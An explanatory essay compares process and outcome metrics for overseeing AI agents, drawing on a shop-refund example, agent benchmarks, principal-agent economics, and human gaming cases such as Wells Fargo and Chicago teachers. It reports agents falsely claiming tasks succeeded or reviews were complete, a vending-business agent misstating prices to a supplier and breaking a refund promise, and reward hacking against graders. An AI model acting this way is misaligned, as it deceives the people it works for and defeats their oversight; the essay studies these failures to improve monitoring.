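# Process-based and outcome-based metrics for monitoring the work of AI agents

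## What is measured when an agent does delegated work

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools and changing files, records or accounts. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and review documents. The person or organisation that hands over the work is the agent's principal. The principal usually isn't watching while the agent works, but can use two kinds of metric to find out how the work went. A process metric scores the record of the steps the agent took, and an outcome metric scores the state of the world when the agent stops. Both kinds can rate good work as bad or bad work as good, but they make these errors in different situations.

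### One refund, from request to closing message

Take an online shop that lets an agent handle refunds. The agent is a language model with a handful of tools: it can look up customers and orders, open the shop's refund policy, issue refunds of up to $100 and send messages. One run might go like this:

1. A customer writes that the $40 kettle she ordered arrived cracked, and she wants her money back. The agent asks for her order number and email address.
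2. The agent calls a tool that compares her answers with the customer record. The tool returns a match.
3. The agent opens the policy, which allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days once the customer has confirmed. It asks her to confirm, and she does.
4. The agent calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The shop's software adds a refund to its database and returns a confirmation.
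5. The agent writes to the customer that her refund is done.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines terms that fit this run. The task is the job and its criteria for success, here refunding this kettle under this policy. A trial, or run, is one attempt at the task. The trace, also called the transcript or trajectory, is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and tool result and any reasoning the model writes down. The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends. A grader is the program, AI model or person that scores a trace or an outcome.

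We need a separate word for trials because a model's output varies, so the same agent can succeed at a task in one trial and fail in the next. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on customer-service tasks with simulated customers. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single trials on the retail tasks. Its chance of succeeding in all eight trials of the same task, averaged over those tasks, was about 25%.

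The agent's message "Your refund is done" is part of the trace, and so is the confirmation that the refund tool returned in step 4. The outcome is the refund in the shop's database. The confirmation is good evidence of that outcome, but an outcome check reads the database itself after the run.

An agent's closing message and the database disagree often enough to matter. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, searched 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, for cases in which the agent had claimed success. In one, an airline agent tells a customer about a $686 refund to her card, but the database has no record of it. These false successes made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail tasks and 3% in telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has her own tools and can see whether her phone works. Advani suspects that this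 independent check keeps false claims down, but he wants more settings of that kind before calling it the cause. He classified the runs with a program that matched phrases in the closing messages. It left about a fifth of the failures unclassified, and agreed with a hand check of 200 classified runs in 91.5% of cases.

An agent's report of success is distinct from the outcome, even when the report is stored in a database. In AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, but the outcome is whether the payment or the calendar entry exists. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs of older models in which the agent had filled in the field, and in 1,425 of them it had written "success".

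Sometimes, though, a message is part of the job. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to know how much she would save in each of two ways. Yao and colleagues give full marks only if the final database matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain both figures. Measuring the outcome of that task therefore requires checking part of the trace.

### Who writes which part of the trace

A trace has three layers: the action log, the visible reasoning and the report. The environment, meaning the software in which the agent works, records each tool call and its result in the action log. The agent chooses the calls, but as long as it cannot write to the log itself, only calls it made appear there. The model writes the visible reasoning, in which it works out what to do next, and the report, which is whatever it tells the customer or the principal about its work. In the refund run, the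 log shows an identity check that returned a match, the reasoning might include "damaged on arrival, within 30 days, policy allows it", and the report is the closing message.

A principal who reads only the agent's report has to trust it, and several studies from 2026 have checked such reports against the logs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gave twelve models long but feasible review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. It counted a file as covered if even one line unique to that file had reached the model. Even by that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap, although nobody had pressed it to hide anything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted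 defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on catching false completion reports, compares an agent's work with its final report using two scores, each 0 or 1. The work score is 1 if the trace supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and the report score is 1 if the report claims completion. The report is faithful when the scores match, so an agent that fails and says so counts as faithful. The failure to look for is a work score of 0 with a report score of 1.

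A log of steps that really happened does not guarantee the result either. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) and reported "Done". It had done all of this, but the pull request the user wanted updated was tracking a different branch in somebody else's copy of the project, so the agent's work never reached it.

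An agent's reasoning can also contradict its messages. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes agents that each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In its reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 set its offer to a new supplier at about 0.79 of the prices it had agreed with its distributor. In its email to the supplier, it presented these lower figures as roughly what the distributor had charged. On its own, the email looks like ordinary haggling. Visible reasoning is still only text that the model wrote, though, and Smyth and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' explanations left out what had driven their answers.

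So a process metric is only as good as the layer it draws on. The log is the best evidence that a step took place, but a logged identity check shows only that the agent made the call and got an answer, not that it took the answer into account.

### Watching, choosing and training

How far a principal can trust a metric also depends on what the principal uses the score for. Optimisation pressure, the usual name for how strongly a score shapes behaviour, rises across three uses.

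A metric can be used only for monitoring, as when the shop displays its agent's refund score on a dashboard and the score has no effect on how the agent behaves. Anthropic recommends this kind of monitoring after launch to catch unforeseen problems, but warns that live traffic comes without known right answers to grade against.

Suppose the shop runs ten candidate agents on the same test tasks and deploys the one with the highest score. The test doesn't change any of the agents, but this way of choosing favors an agent that scores well for a bad reason. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them does.

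In training, the score becomes the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever behaviour earned it. If a confident closing message earns reward whether or not the refund exists, training will make such messages more common.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A measure is useful because it usually rises and falls with the thing people care about. But those who try to raise the score also find ways to do so without doing more of what it was meant to measure, and these are often the easiest ways to get a high score. Using them is called gaming, or reward hacking when an AI system does it to the score that its developers train or test it on.

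*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, uses a numerical example to show how choosing models with a test differs from training them against it. In its example, developers' training recipes produce an aligned model, one that does what they intend, only 10% of the time. The developers have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 18 pass: 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developers discard every model that fails and start again with another recipe, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

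Suppose instead that they train against the test, and that a small adjustment can turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training will tend to make that adjustment, so the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%, the same as with no test. The post compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and the first passer-by translates it with ChatGPT.

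The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the post admits that the 10% is a judgment about how training behaves. It also admits that real developers don't sample at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which makes choosing somewhat like training. The benefit shrinks with worse starting odds. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, choosing by the test raises the developers' chance of getting an aligned model to 2%. One commenter objected that recipes tend to succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the clean split between choosing with a test and training on it, because an ordinary training objective already contains many rough stand-ins for alignment. It argues that some measures are better kept in reserve and others used in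 training. These points don't make a test useful if a model can pass it without being any better and training rewards passing it.

### Two tests for any metric

Good work should score well on a metric even if the agent did it in an unexpected way. The metric should also remain informative after a principal has selected or trained agents to score well on it.

The first requirement is hard because an agent can do the work in an unexpected way. Two runs can differ in ways the principal would accept if fully informed, and such differences are called legitimate variation. For example, an agent might read the refund policy before or after it checks the customer's identity. Other cases are harder to judge. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better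 for the user. Whether that was good work depends on whose agent it was, since an airline might well not want its own agent to find loopholes for passengers.

The vending-machine simulation scores an agent only on the money it makes. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 to make as much money as it could put enough pressure on it to break a promise. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* recounts how, in an earlier round, the model agreed to refund a simulated customer for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Withholding the refund left more money in the account, so breaking the promise improved the agent's score.

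A metric can be wrong in two directions. False rejection is good work that the metric marks as bad, and false acceptance is bad work that it marks as good. Both kinds of metric make both errors, as the kettle refund can show:

| | The metric accepts the run | The metric rejects the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Good work** | Correct | **False rejection.** Process metric: the grader expects the identity check before the policy lookup, and the agent did them the other way round. Outcome metric: the grader expects a refund to the card, but the customer chose store credit, which the policy also allows. |
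| **Bad work** | **False acceptance.** Process metric: the agent made every expected call in the right order, but the refund tool returned an error and no refund exists. Outcome metric: the right refund is in the database, but the agent never checked who was asking for it. | Correct |

The last of these errors, in which an agent reaches a correct outcome by breaking a rule, is called corrupt success. Yao and colleagues anticipated it in their own benchmark, where an agent can get full marks for a return that the customer never confirmed. The benchmark also produces false rejections. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, some tasks in the original are still impossible to solve and others have more than one correct final state, even after revisions.

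### Milestones between process and outcome

Process and outcome are the ends of a range. The research organisation Ought describes this range for the training of AI systems and expects most systems to end up somewhere inside it. At the outcome end, a question-answering system learns only from ratings of its final answers. At the process end, its designers train each stage separately on human examples of writing search queries, extracting passages and summarising them. In between, they keep the stages but let the system learn which queries lead to well-rated answers. Ought prefers the process end because it uses no outcome measure that could be gamed, and because the outcomes of some work, such as forecasts for decades ahead, are not known in time to score them.

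In delegated work, milestones are in the middle of the range. They are states that the world should pass through on the way to the result, such as "the customer's identity is verified" in the refund run. Checking this milestone is stricter than checking only the final database, but looser than checking a list of expected calls because the agent can choose which questions to ask. Milestones also let a grader tell failures apart. Anthropic recommends partial credit for this reason, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

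The principal partly chooses where the range ends. If the run stops at the closing message, the outcome is the refund in the shop's database. For the customer, that refund is another milestone, and the outcome is the $40 back on her card a few days later.

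## When to measure the work and when to measure the result

Employers had to choose between watching work and checking its results long before AI agents existed. Economists also call someone who does work for a principal an "agent", but they usually mean a person, such as an employee or a building contractor. Researchers in management and economics have theories about when to watch such workers and when to judge them by results. Much of this applies to AI agents, though some of it assumes that the agent is a person.

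### Known steps and visible results

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) compares two departments of a parts distributor. The purchasing department, with 22 employees, bought about 100,000 different items a year. Its officers asked three or four manufacturers for a price and chose one, so their manager could judge them by what they paid without following how they worked. The warehouses, with about 1,400 employees, had no such simple measure. A foreman watched people pick and pack, asked them why they did a job in a certain way, and checked each worker's output at the end of the day.

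Ouchi takes the head counts as a sign that results are cheaper to check than work. They are weaker evidence than they look, since packing boxes takes many hands, and purchasing had slightly more managers per employee than the warehouses did. But his account of when each method is possible doesn't depend on them. A principal can measure behaviour if he knows which steps produce the result, and output if he can observe the result. Ouchi gives an example of each combination:

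| | The principal knows which steps produce the result | The principal doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Can measure the result** | Measure either: the Apollo moon programme | Measure output: the buyers for a fashion boutique |
| **Can't measure the result** | Measure behaviour: a tin-can plant | Measure neither: a research laboratory |

Ouchi argues that nobody needs to inspect tin cans, even though it's easy to do, because if every step in making them goes as it should, the cans must be good. The owner of a boutique can't write down the rules for buying dresses that will sell, but can judge each buyer by how far the shop had to mark down the dresses left over. The Apollo controllers monitored every step, although they could have waited to see whether the capsule came back, because a single failure would have been too damaging.

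In the laboratory, nobody can write rules for making a discovery, and people may take ten to fifty years to appreciate one. For such work, Ouchi advises relying on choosing the right people, which he calls clan control. The laboratory hires a few researchers whose long training has taught them the values of their profession, and it keeps up rituals, such as seminars and journal articles, that reward commitment to those values. If the principal insists on measuring such work, Ouchi expects the system to reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour. An organisation that judges people by their values can allow wide, legitimate differences in how they work. However, clan control corrects mistakes slowly, and a group can go far wrong before anyone notices.

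Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, adds the costs of information and risk to Ouchi's account. Ouchi treats what a principal can see as a property of the task, while Eisenhardt, drawing on economics, treats information as something the principal can buy, for example by hiring more supervisors. A shop assistant on commission also earns less in a bad year even if he sells as well as anyone could, and a worker who dislikes that risk wants extra pay for bearing it. Uncertain results are therefore a reason to pay for behaviour instead of results.

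She tested these ideas on 54 small shops in a shopping centre near San Francisco, treating salaries and hourly wages as pay for behaviour and commissions as pay for results. The nature of the selling job was the best predictor of how a shop paid, and uncertainty was the weakest. Shops were more likely to pay commission when a sale took a lot of service and training, which made the job hard to reduce to a routine. Salaries were more common where managers could easily watch the staff, and in small chains, for which commissions were expensive to administer.

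A rule built from these factors classified 83% of the shops correctly, while guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 61%. Eisenhardt fitted the rule to the same shops it classified, so the 83% somewhat overstates how well it would classify other shops. Her data show how shops paid their staff, but not which kind of pay worked better. She chose retail because she expected competition to push shops towards efficient methods of pay.

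Eisenhardt agrees that a principal can hire people with the right preferences when both the work and its result are hard to measure, but she adds two other options. The principal can redesign the job as a routine whose steps are easy to observe, or pay for better information about what the worker does. The principal of an AI agent can do either, by splitting a long task into stages with a milestone after each or by logging more of the run.

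### When a metric covers only part of the job

Most jobs don't fit neatly into one cell of Ouchi's table, because a principal can measure some parts of them and not others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing for the basic skills the test covers. In a job with several parts, incentive pay affects how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

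A model of a building contractor shows how harmful it can be to reward only what is measurable. The contractor divides his attention between something the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, and something she can't, such as care over details. The job is worthless to her if he ignores the details. He will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides it. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, he moves all of his attention to speed, because time spent on details earns him nothing extra. The best contract in this model pays the fixed fee and no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk at all.

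The conclusion assumes that the contractor is willing to do decent work without a bonus and that time spent on one activity doesn't make the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when work on one activity does make the other easier, as it would if teaching basic skills made higher ones easier to teach, the case for rewarding the measured activity is stronger.

A principal has other tools besides rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers should restrict workers' actions most tightly where performance is hardest to measure. The online shop's $100 limit on refunds is one such restriction, and it caps the damage from mistakes that no metric catches. They also recommend grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. The shop could let one agent issue refunds and score it strictly on correct database entries,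 and send angry customers to a second agent that it doesn't select or train on any such score.

Employers seem to mix several methods. *Performance Measure Properties* (2007) reports that firms use multiple bonuses to balance the different parts of a job, and deter manipulation with rewards they decide on only after the work is done. A manager who sees that a worker gamed the bonus formula can then withhold the later reward.

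A model by the economist George Baker quantifies the loss from an incomplete metric. In a simple version, a worker puts efforts e = (e₁, e₂) into two activities. Each unit of effort is worth f₁ to the principal in the first activity and f₂ in the second, so the total value is f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂, where f = (f₁, f₂). The principal can't observe that value and has to use a metric equal to g·e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂. She pays the worker a fixed sum plus the metric times a weight b. The worker's disutility from effort is ½(e₁² + e₂²), or ½|e|², so each further unit is harder than the last. Both are risk-neutral.

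1. The worker picks the efforts that maximise b(g·e) − ½|e|². The answer is e = bg, so he divides his effort in the proportions that the metric rewards.
2. The gain to be shared is the value minus the cost of effort. With e = bg, it is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|². The fixed sum drops out because it only moves money between the two.
3. This gain is largest when b = (f·g)/|g|². If θ is the angle between f and g, the best weight can be written as (|f|/|g|) cos θ.
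4. With that weight, the gain is ½|f|² cos² θ. A principal who could reward value directly would get e = f and a gain of ½|f|². The metric therefore delivers a share cos² θ of what is attainable.

Suppose a worker at the shop has to enter correct refunds and check who is asking for them, and both matter equally, so f = (1, 1). The metric counts only the refunds, so g = (1, 0). The angle between these is 45 degrees and the best weight is 1. The worker puts one unit of effort into refunds and none into checks, which produces a value of 1 at a cost of ½. If the shop could reward both activities, he would put one unit into each, for a value of 2 at a cost of 1. The metric therefore achieves a gain of ½, half of what is possible. If the shop doubles the weight, he puts two units into refunds, value and cost are both 2, and the gain is zero. At any higher weight, the shop would do better with no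 bonus.

The same formula covers gaming. If the second activity is writing confident closing messages, which are worth nothing to the shop but raise the score three times as fast as real work does, then f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 3). The best weight and the share of the attainable gain both fall to a tenth.

Past records may not reveal the angle, because a metric can track value closely until rewards depend on it (Goodhart's law). In the first example, adding a second metric that counts identity checks would fix the problem completely, since the shop could then give each activity a weight of 1. This is the basic case for scoring process and outcome together, and it holds only if the second metric really measures the checks.

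### Rare harm takes many runs to count

An outcome metric can cover exactly what the principal cares about and still be too noisy to use. Suppose the shop wants to compare two refund agents. With either agent, 1% of runs end in harm for reasons unrelated to identity checks, and one in ten skipped checks leads to additional harm, such as a refund to a thief. The first agent skips the check in 10% of runs and the second in 20%, so their total rates of harm are 2% and 3%. The shop can compare the agents by how often they cause harm or by how often they skip the check.

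A standard approximation for the number of runs needed from each agent is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two true rates. The 7.85 comes from two customary standards. A real difference of this size should show up as statistically significant 80% of the time (the test's power), and two equally good agents should appear to differ only 5% of the time (its significance level).

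The formula gives about 3,800 runs per agent to distinguish harm in 2% of runs from harm in 3%, and about 200 to distinguish skipped checks in 10% of runs from skipped checks in 20%. After 200 runs each, the shop would expect 20 skipped checks from one agent and 40 from the other, but only 4 harmful runs against 6, a difference that often arises by chance. A clean record isn't very reassuring either, because an agent that does harm in 2% of runs has about a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without doing any.

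These figures assume the runs are independent. Ten attempts at each of 380 tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 3,800 tasks, because an agent tends to fail the same tasks each time.

Hospitals have the same problem with death rates. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how long it would take to tell a good hospital from a bad one by its treatment of heart attacks. They considered four treatments that trials had shown to save lives: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. They estimated that 30% of patients would die in a hospital that used none of these and 14% in one that made the best use of them all. They then imagined two hospitals with identical patients, each admitting 450 a year, and applied the same 80% and 5% standards.

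| Deaths in the two hospitals | Data needed if they compare deaths | Data needed if they compare treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 21% | 1 year | 12 patients per hospital |
| 30% and 25% | 3 years (1,350 patients per hospital) | 27 patients per hospital |
| 30% and 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

Real comparisons of death rates are harder still, because one hospital's patients are often sicker than another's. Mant and Hicks also made generous assumptions about how many lives the treatments save, which makes deaths look like a more sensitive measure than they are.

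The set-up favors the process measure in one way, though, because the worse hospital uses none of the treatments, and a small difference is easiest to detect when one side is at zero. If the hospitals instead made 50% and 56% of the best possible use of the treatments, then by the formula above, comparing treatment would take more than two years. Comparing deaths would still take almost 60.

Process measures also make it easier to see what to fix. The editorial *Assessing the quality of care* gives the example of a hospital where only 30% of eligible patients get clot-dissolving drugs within six hours. That hospital clearly needs to treat more of these patients in time, but if the staff knew only that the death rate was high, they would still have to find out what was wrong.

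All of this depends on the treatments working. Mant and Hicks could rely on randomised trials, and they warn against monitoring a process without evidence that it improves results. If skipped identity checks never led to a bad refund, the shop could still find a difference between its agents in just as few runs, but the difference would be irrelevant. Mant and Hicks also left out things that no list of drugs covers, such as the skill of the team that responds to a cardiac arrest. A death rate does reflect that skill. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) supports continuing to measure outcomes because they include such factors and because they matter more in themselves.

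### Where an AI agent differs from an employee

An AI agent earns no wage or income from its score, so it needs no compensation for risk. By Eisenhardt's reasoning, a principal whose worker doesn't mind risk only has to compare the cost of measuring behaviour with the cost of measuring results. Risk was also the weakest factor in the shops she studied. Distortion remains a problem, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor neglects the details even if he is indifferent to risk.

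Effort is a less clear case. An agent doesn't get tired, but its runs have limits on length and cost, and it can stop early. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested left files unread in most of their review jobs, although they had no financial incentive to skip them. Whatever the cause, to an observer this looks like a worker skipping part of the job.

In Baker's model, however, effort becomes more burdensome as the worker does more, so he stops when the bonus no longer makes up for it, whether or not the activity is useful. Training has no such limit and keeps changing the model as long as some change raises the score. Developers can end training early or penalise large changes to the model, but then they have to decide how much change to allow without being able to observe the value they are trying to protect.

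A bonus leaves a worker's character and habits mostly unchanged, whereas training can change a model's dispositions. Employers who paid for activity have often received activity without results, but their workers still had professional pride, colleagues and a reputation to keep. A low weight on a poor metric may be tolerable in a workplace but too much in training, where the same reward applies over a great many runs and models have learned to produce steps that merely score well.

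AI agents are much easier to monitor than people. In the shops Eisenhardt studied, the size of the floor and the number of staff per supervisor limited what a manager could see. Ouchi points out that close monitoring also reduces goodwill, because it offends people's sense of autonomy and leaves them merely compliant. An agent's environment can record every tool call for almost nothing, and doing so doesn't drive staff away. But somebody still has to read the records, and more logging doesn't meet the other half of Ouchi's condition, which is knowing the right steps. For example, even with a complete log of an agent's search for a new drug, nobody knows which steps it should have taken.

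Counting results is often easier with agents, too. A company can run an agent on thousands of simulated requests, whereas a hospital can't admit another thousand heart-attack patients to settle a comparison. Every copy of the agent is the same model, so those runs are evidence about all of its copies, which isn't true of a sample of employees. But the copies also share the same flaws, and the simulations only reveal the kinds of harm that somebody thought to simulate.

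Clan control is the hardest part to transfer. Chaigneau (2026) gives a recent version of it for companies in *Misaligned agents*, arguing that firms do best when they hire managers whose own preferences lean towards whatever the firm measures poorly. The firm can then pay large bonuses for what it measures well and rely on the managers' preferences to protect the rest. An AI developer might likewise try to train a model to care about the parts of a job that no metric covers.

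But members of a profession get to know one another over years of shared work, while a principal choosing an AI model has mostly its test results to go on. Tests meant to show a model's dispositions are metrics too, and developers can make them unreliable by training against them. A principal who trusts a model's dispositions may have good reason to use weaker incentives, but should still keep checking.

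### Questions to ask of a task

A principal choosing between the two can start by considering whether the result will be visible soon enough to act on. The refund appears in the shop's database within seconds, but it may not be clear whether the money went to the right person until the real customer complains weeks later. Similarly, software tests run at once, but the problems caused by badly organised code appear when somebody has to change it. In both cases the quick metric covers only part of the value, and Baker's formula shows how much value can be lost by optimising hard for that part alone. Where the whole result is visible quickly and the shop has plenty of runs, an outcome metric is the natural choice, and it leaves the agent free to work in its own way.

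The principal also needs to know which steps are necessary, not just which are usual. Most good refund runs may open the policy before looking up the customer, but nothing depends on that order. Checking the customer's identity is necessary because skipping it lets thieves collect refunds. A step can also be required in its own right, such as getting the customer's consent, even if leaving it out wouldn't change the final database. When a step's effect is uncertain, the shop can run the same agent on the same test cases with and without it and compare the results, much as the trials behind Mant and Hicks's figures did with drugs. Employers can rarely do this with human workers. If the shop can't say why a step is needed, a metric that requires it will mostly produce false rejections.

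The choice also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. If the shop can reverse a wrong refund, it can wait for outcomes and correct them. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records or sends them to a stranger, an outcome metric only records the harm after it has happened. A process score calculated after the run is just as late, so such a task needs a check on each critical step before the next one begins, like the checks the Apollo controllers made.

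Some tasks are hard to monitor by either process or outcome. Suppose a company wants an agent to negotiate a ten-year lease. The company won't know for years whether the terms were good, nobody can list the steps of a good negotiation, and a signature binds the company. For a human negotiator, Ouchi would advise hiring somebody trustworthy. With an AI agent, the company can follow Holmstrom and Milgrom and restrict what the agent may do, letting it draft the offers while a person decides whether to sign.

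## What happened when workplaces measured activity or results

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a contractor paid for speed neglects the details but does finish on time. Real workers have sometimes faked the result itself, or taken only the jobs that would make their results look good. Others have kept up an activity because their employer counted it, whether or not it was useful. The best-documented cases come from a bank, a school system and several hospitals.

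### Faking the result

From at least 2000 until 2016, Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, reported to investors the average number of its products held by each customer household, which it called the cross-sell metric. It presented the metric's growth as proof that it was good at selling customers more products they needed. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, the number of products sold counted heavily in the evaluation of everyone from tellers to regional executives. By about 2010, people in various parts of the bank thought the sales targets were far too high to meet by selling products customers wanted.

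Employees opened accounts in customers' names without asking them, sometimes with forged signatures. The bank credited a sale only if it met certain conditions, but employees learned to meet those too. Some new accounts had to have money in them, so employees moved the minimum amount from the customer's existing account, a practice known in the bank as simulated funding. A bill-payment account counted only after it had made a payment, so employees talked customers into making a token one. The bank also ran customer satisfaction surveys, and some employees replaced customers' phone numbers with false ones so that the survey wouldn't reach them. These were all extra outcome checks, but an employee with access to the bank's computers could satisfy or evade every one.

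Fake sales then raised later targets, because managers set each year's target as growth on the previous year's sales. Unused debit cards stayed in the cross-sell metric for up to four years. When executives developed a version of the metric that counted only products in use, they found that as many as 10% of the accounts in the published figure had been idle for a year. They never released the new version, partly because they feared investors would ask about past sales practices.

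One of the bank's own investigators called the gaming a "growing plague" in 2004, and employees and customers complained for years. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the gaming in 2013, and its scale became public in September 2016, when the bank settled with regulators. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300. In 2020, it agreed to pay $3 billion to end criminal and civil investigations, as the Department of Justice announced in *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

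The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, also brought charges against five former executives. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* contains allegations, not findings, but its figures may explain why the cheating lasted. About 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding. From July 2014 to April 2015, the bank's monitoring team referred only the top 0.01% of them for investigation, or about three people a month. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank dismissed about 8,520 employees for poor sales. Its head of investigations testified that a boss was almost certain to know when an employee missed a target, but that an employee who issued an unauthorised product was very unlikely to be caught.

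Honest employees who missed their targets were therefore in more danger than those who cheated to meet them. Training could similarly push an AI model toward cheating if the grader marks down every run that falls short but catches few faked successes.

In Chicago, teachers faked test results. From 1996, the city's public school system used a multiple-choice exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, to decide which schools to put on probation and which pupils had to repeat a year. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for classrooms where a teacher or administrator had changed pupils' answers or told pupils the correct ones. They searched every answer from pupils in grades 3 to 8 between 1993 and 2000 for two signs of cheating.

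1. **Scores that jump and then fall back.** Pupils whose teacher has corrected their answers haven't learned anything, so their gains should vanish the next year. Jacob and Levitt gave each classroom the score r² + (1 − s)², where r is the rank of its gain this year among all classrooms, from 0 to 1, and s is the rank of the same pupils' gain the next year. The score is highest for a classroom with the largest gain one year and the smallest the next.
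2. **Improbable answers.** A statistical model predicted how likely each pupil was to give each answer, based on the pupil's background and results in other years. Jacob and Levitt then looked for the least likely block of identical answers in each classroom. They also checked whether pupils' answers were unusually alike, whether they were alike on some questions only, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

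Both signs can have innocent causes. Scores may jump and then fall because a class had a good year followed by a bad one, and answers may look improbable because a teacher spent months on fractions. In most classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated, but jumps followed by falls suddenly became much more common among those with the most improbable answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed this excess to cheating and concluded that cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

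The true figure is probably higher, because the method caught fewer than 60% of simulated cases in which a teacher corrected six answers for half the class. When simulated teachers raised scores by the same amount through good teaching, it wrongly labelled only 2% of them as cheats.

The city then let Jacob and Levitt try the method on new data, as they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). They picked classrooms based on the spring 2002 exam, and specially trained staff retested those classrooms a few weeks later, using a different version of the test and closely guarding the answer sheets. In reading, the average gain across the city was 14.3 points on the test's standard scale.

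| Classrooms | Gain on the first test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

Judged only by their first scores, the classrooms in the top row appeared to have the best teachers in the table. The answer sheets, a kind of trace, showed in which classrooms teachers had probably cheated, and the retest, an outcome the teachers couldn't alter, confirmed it. A check for large gains alone would have missed the classrooms in the second row, whose teachers may have been using the corrected answers to hide poor teaching.

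The schools opened investigations into 29 classrooms. They later fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper at the University of Chicago. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one earlier case in ten years in which the city had disciplined anyone for this.

Weak incentives were enough to produce the cheating. The city didn't replace the staff of a single elementary school on probation in those years, and the rule about repeating a year had no direct effect on teachers' pay. By their strictest definition, Jacob and Levitt suspected cheating in 1.1% of cases, counting each subject in each classroom as one case. In classrooms whose pupils were well below average, the probation policy raised that rate by 0.43 percentage points and the rule about repeating a year raised it by about 0.65. The rate hardly changed in stronger classrooms, where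 neither policy was much of a threat. Cheating was also less common where it took more work. It was 65% less likely in classes that mixed two grades and so needed two sets of correct answers.

### Taking the easy cases

Workers who can choose their cases can also improve their results without faking anything. New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate from coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But surgeons who examine a patient learn more than the state's database contains, so they can improve their adjusted rates by turning away patients who are sicker than their records suggest.

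In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used the records of elderly patients across the country from 1987 to 1994 to test whether report cards made surgeons more selective. They compared bypass patients, whom surgeons can choose because the operation is usually planned, with heart-attack patients, who arrive as emergencies and whom hospitals can't easily choose. If so, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania should have become healthier compared with those in other states, while heart-attack patients should not.

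Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons performed bypasses on healthier patients after report cards were introduced. They estimated how ill patients were from the cost of each patient's hospital care in the year before. This cost fell by about 4–5% among bypass patients relative to other states, but it didn't fall among heart-attack patients. The finding is consistent with an earlier survey they cite, in which 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards. Of the cardiologists who refer patients to them, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

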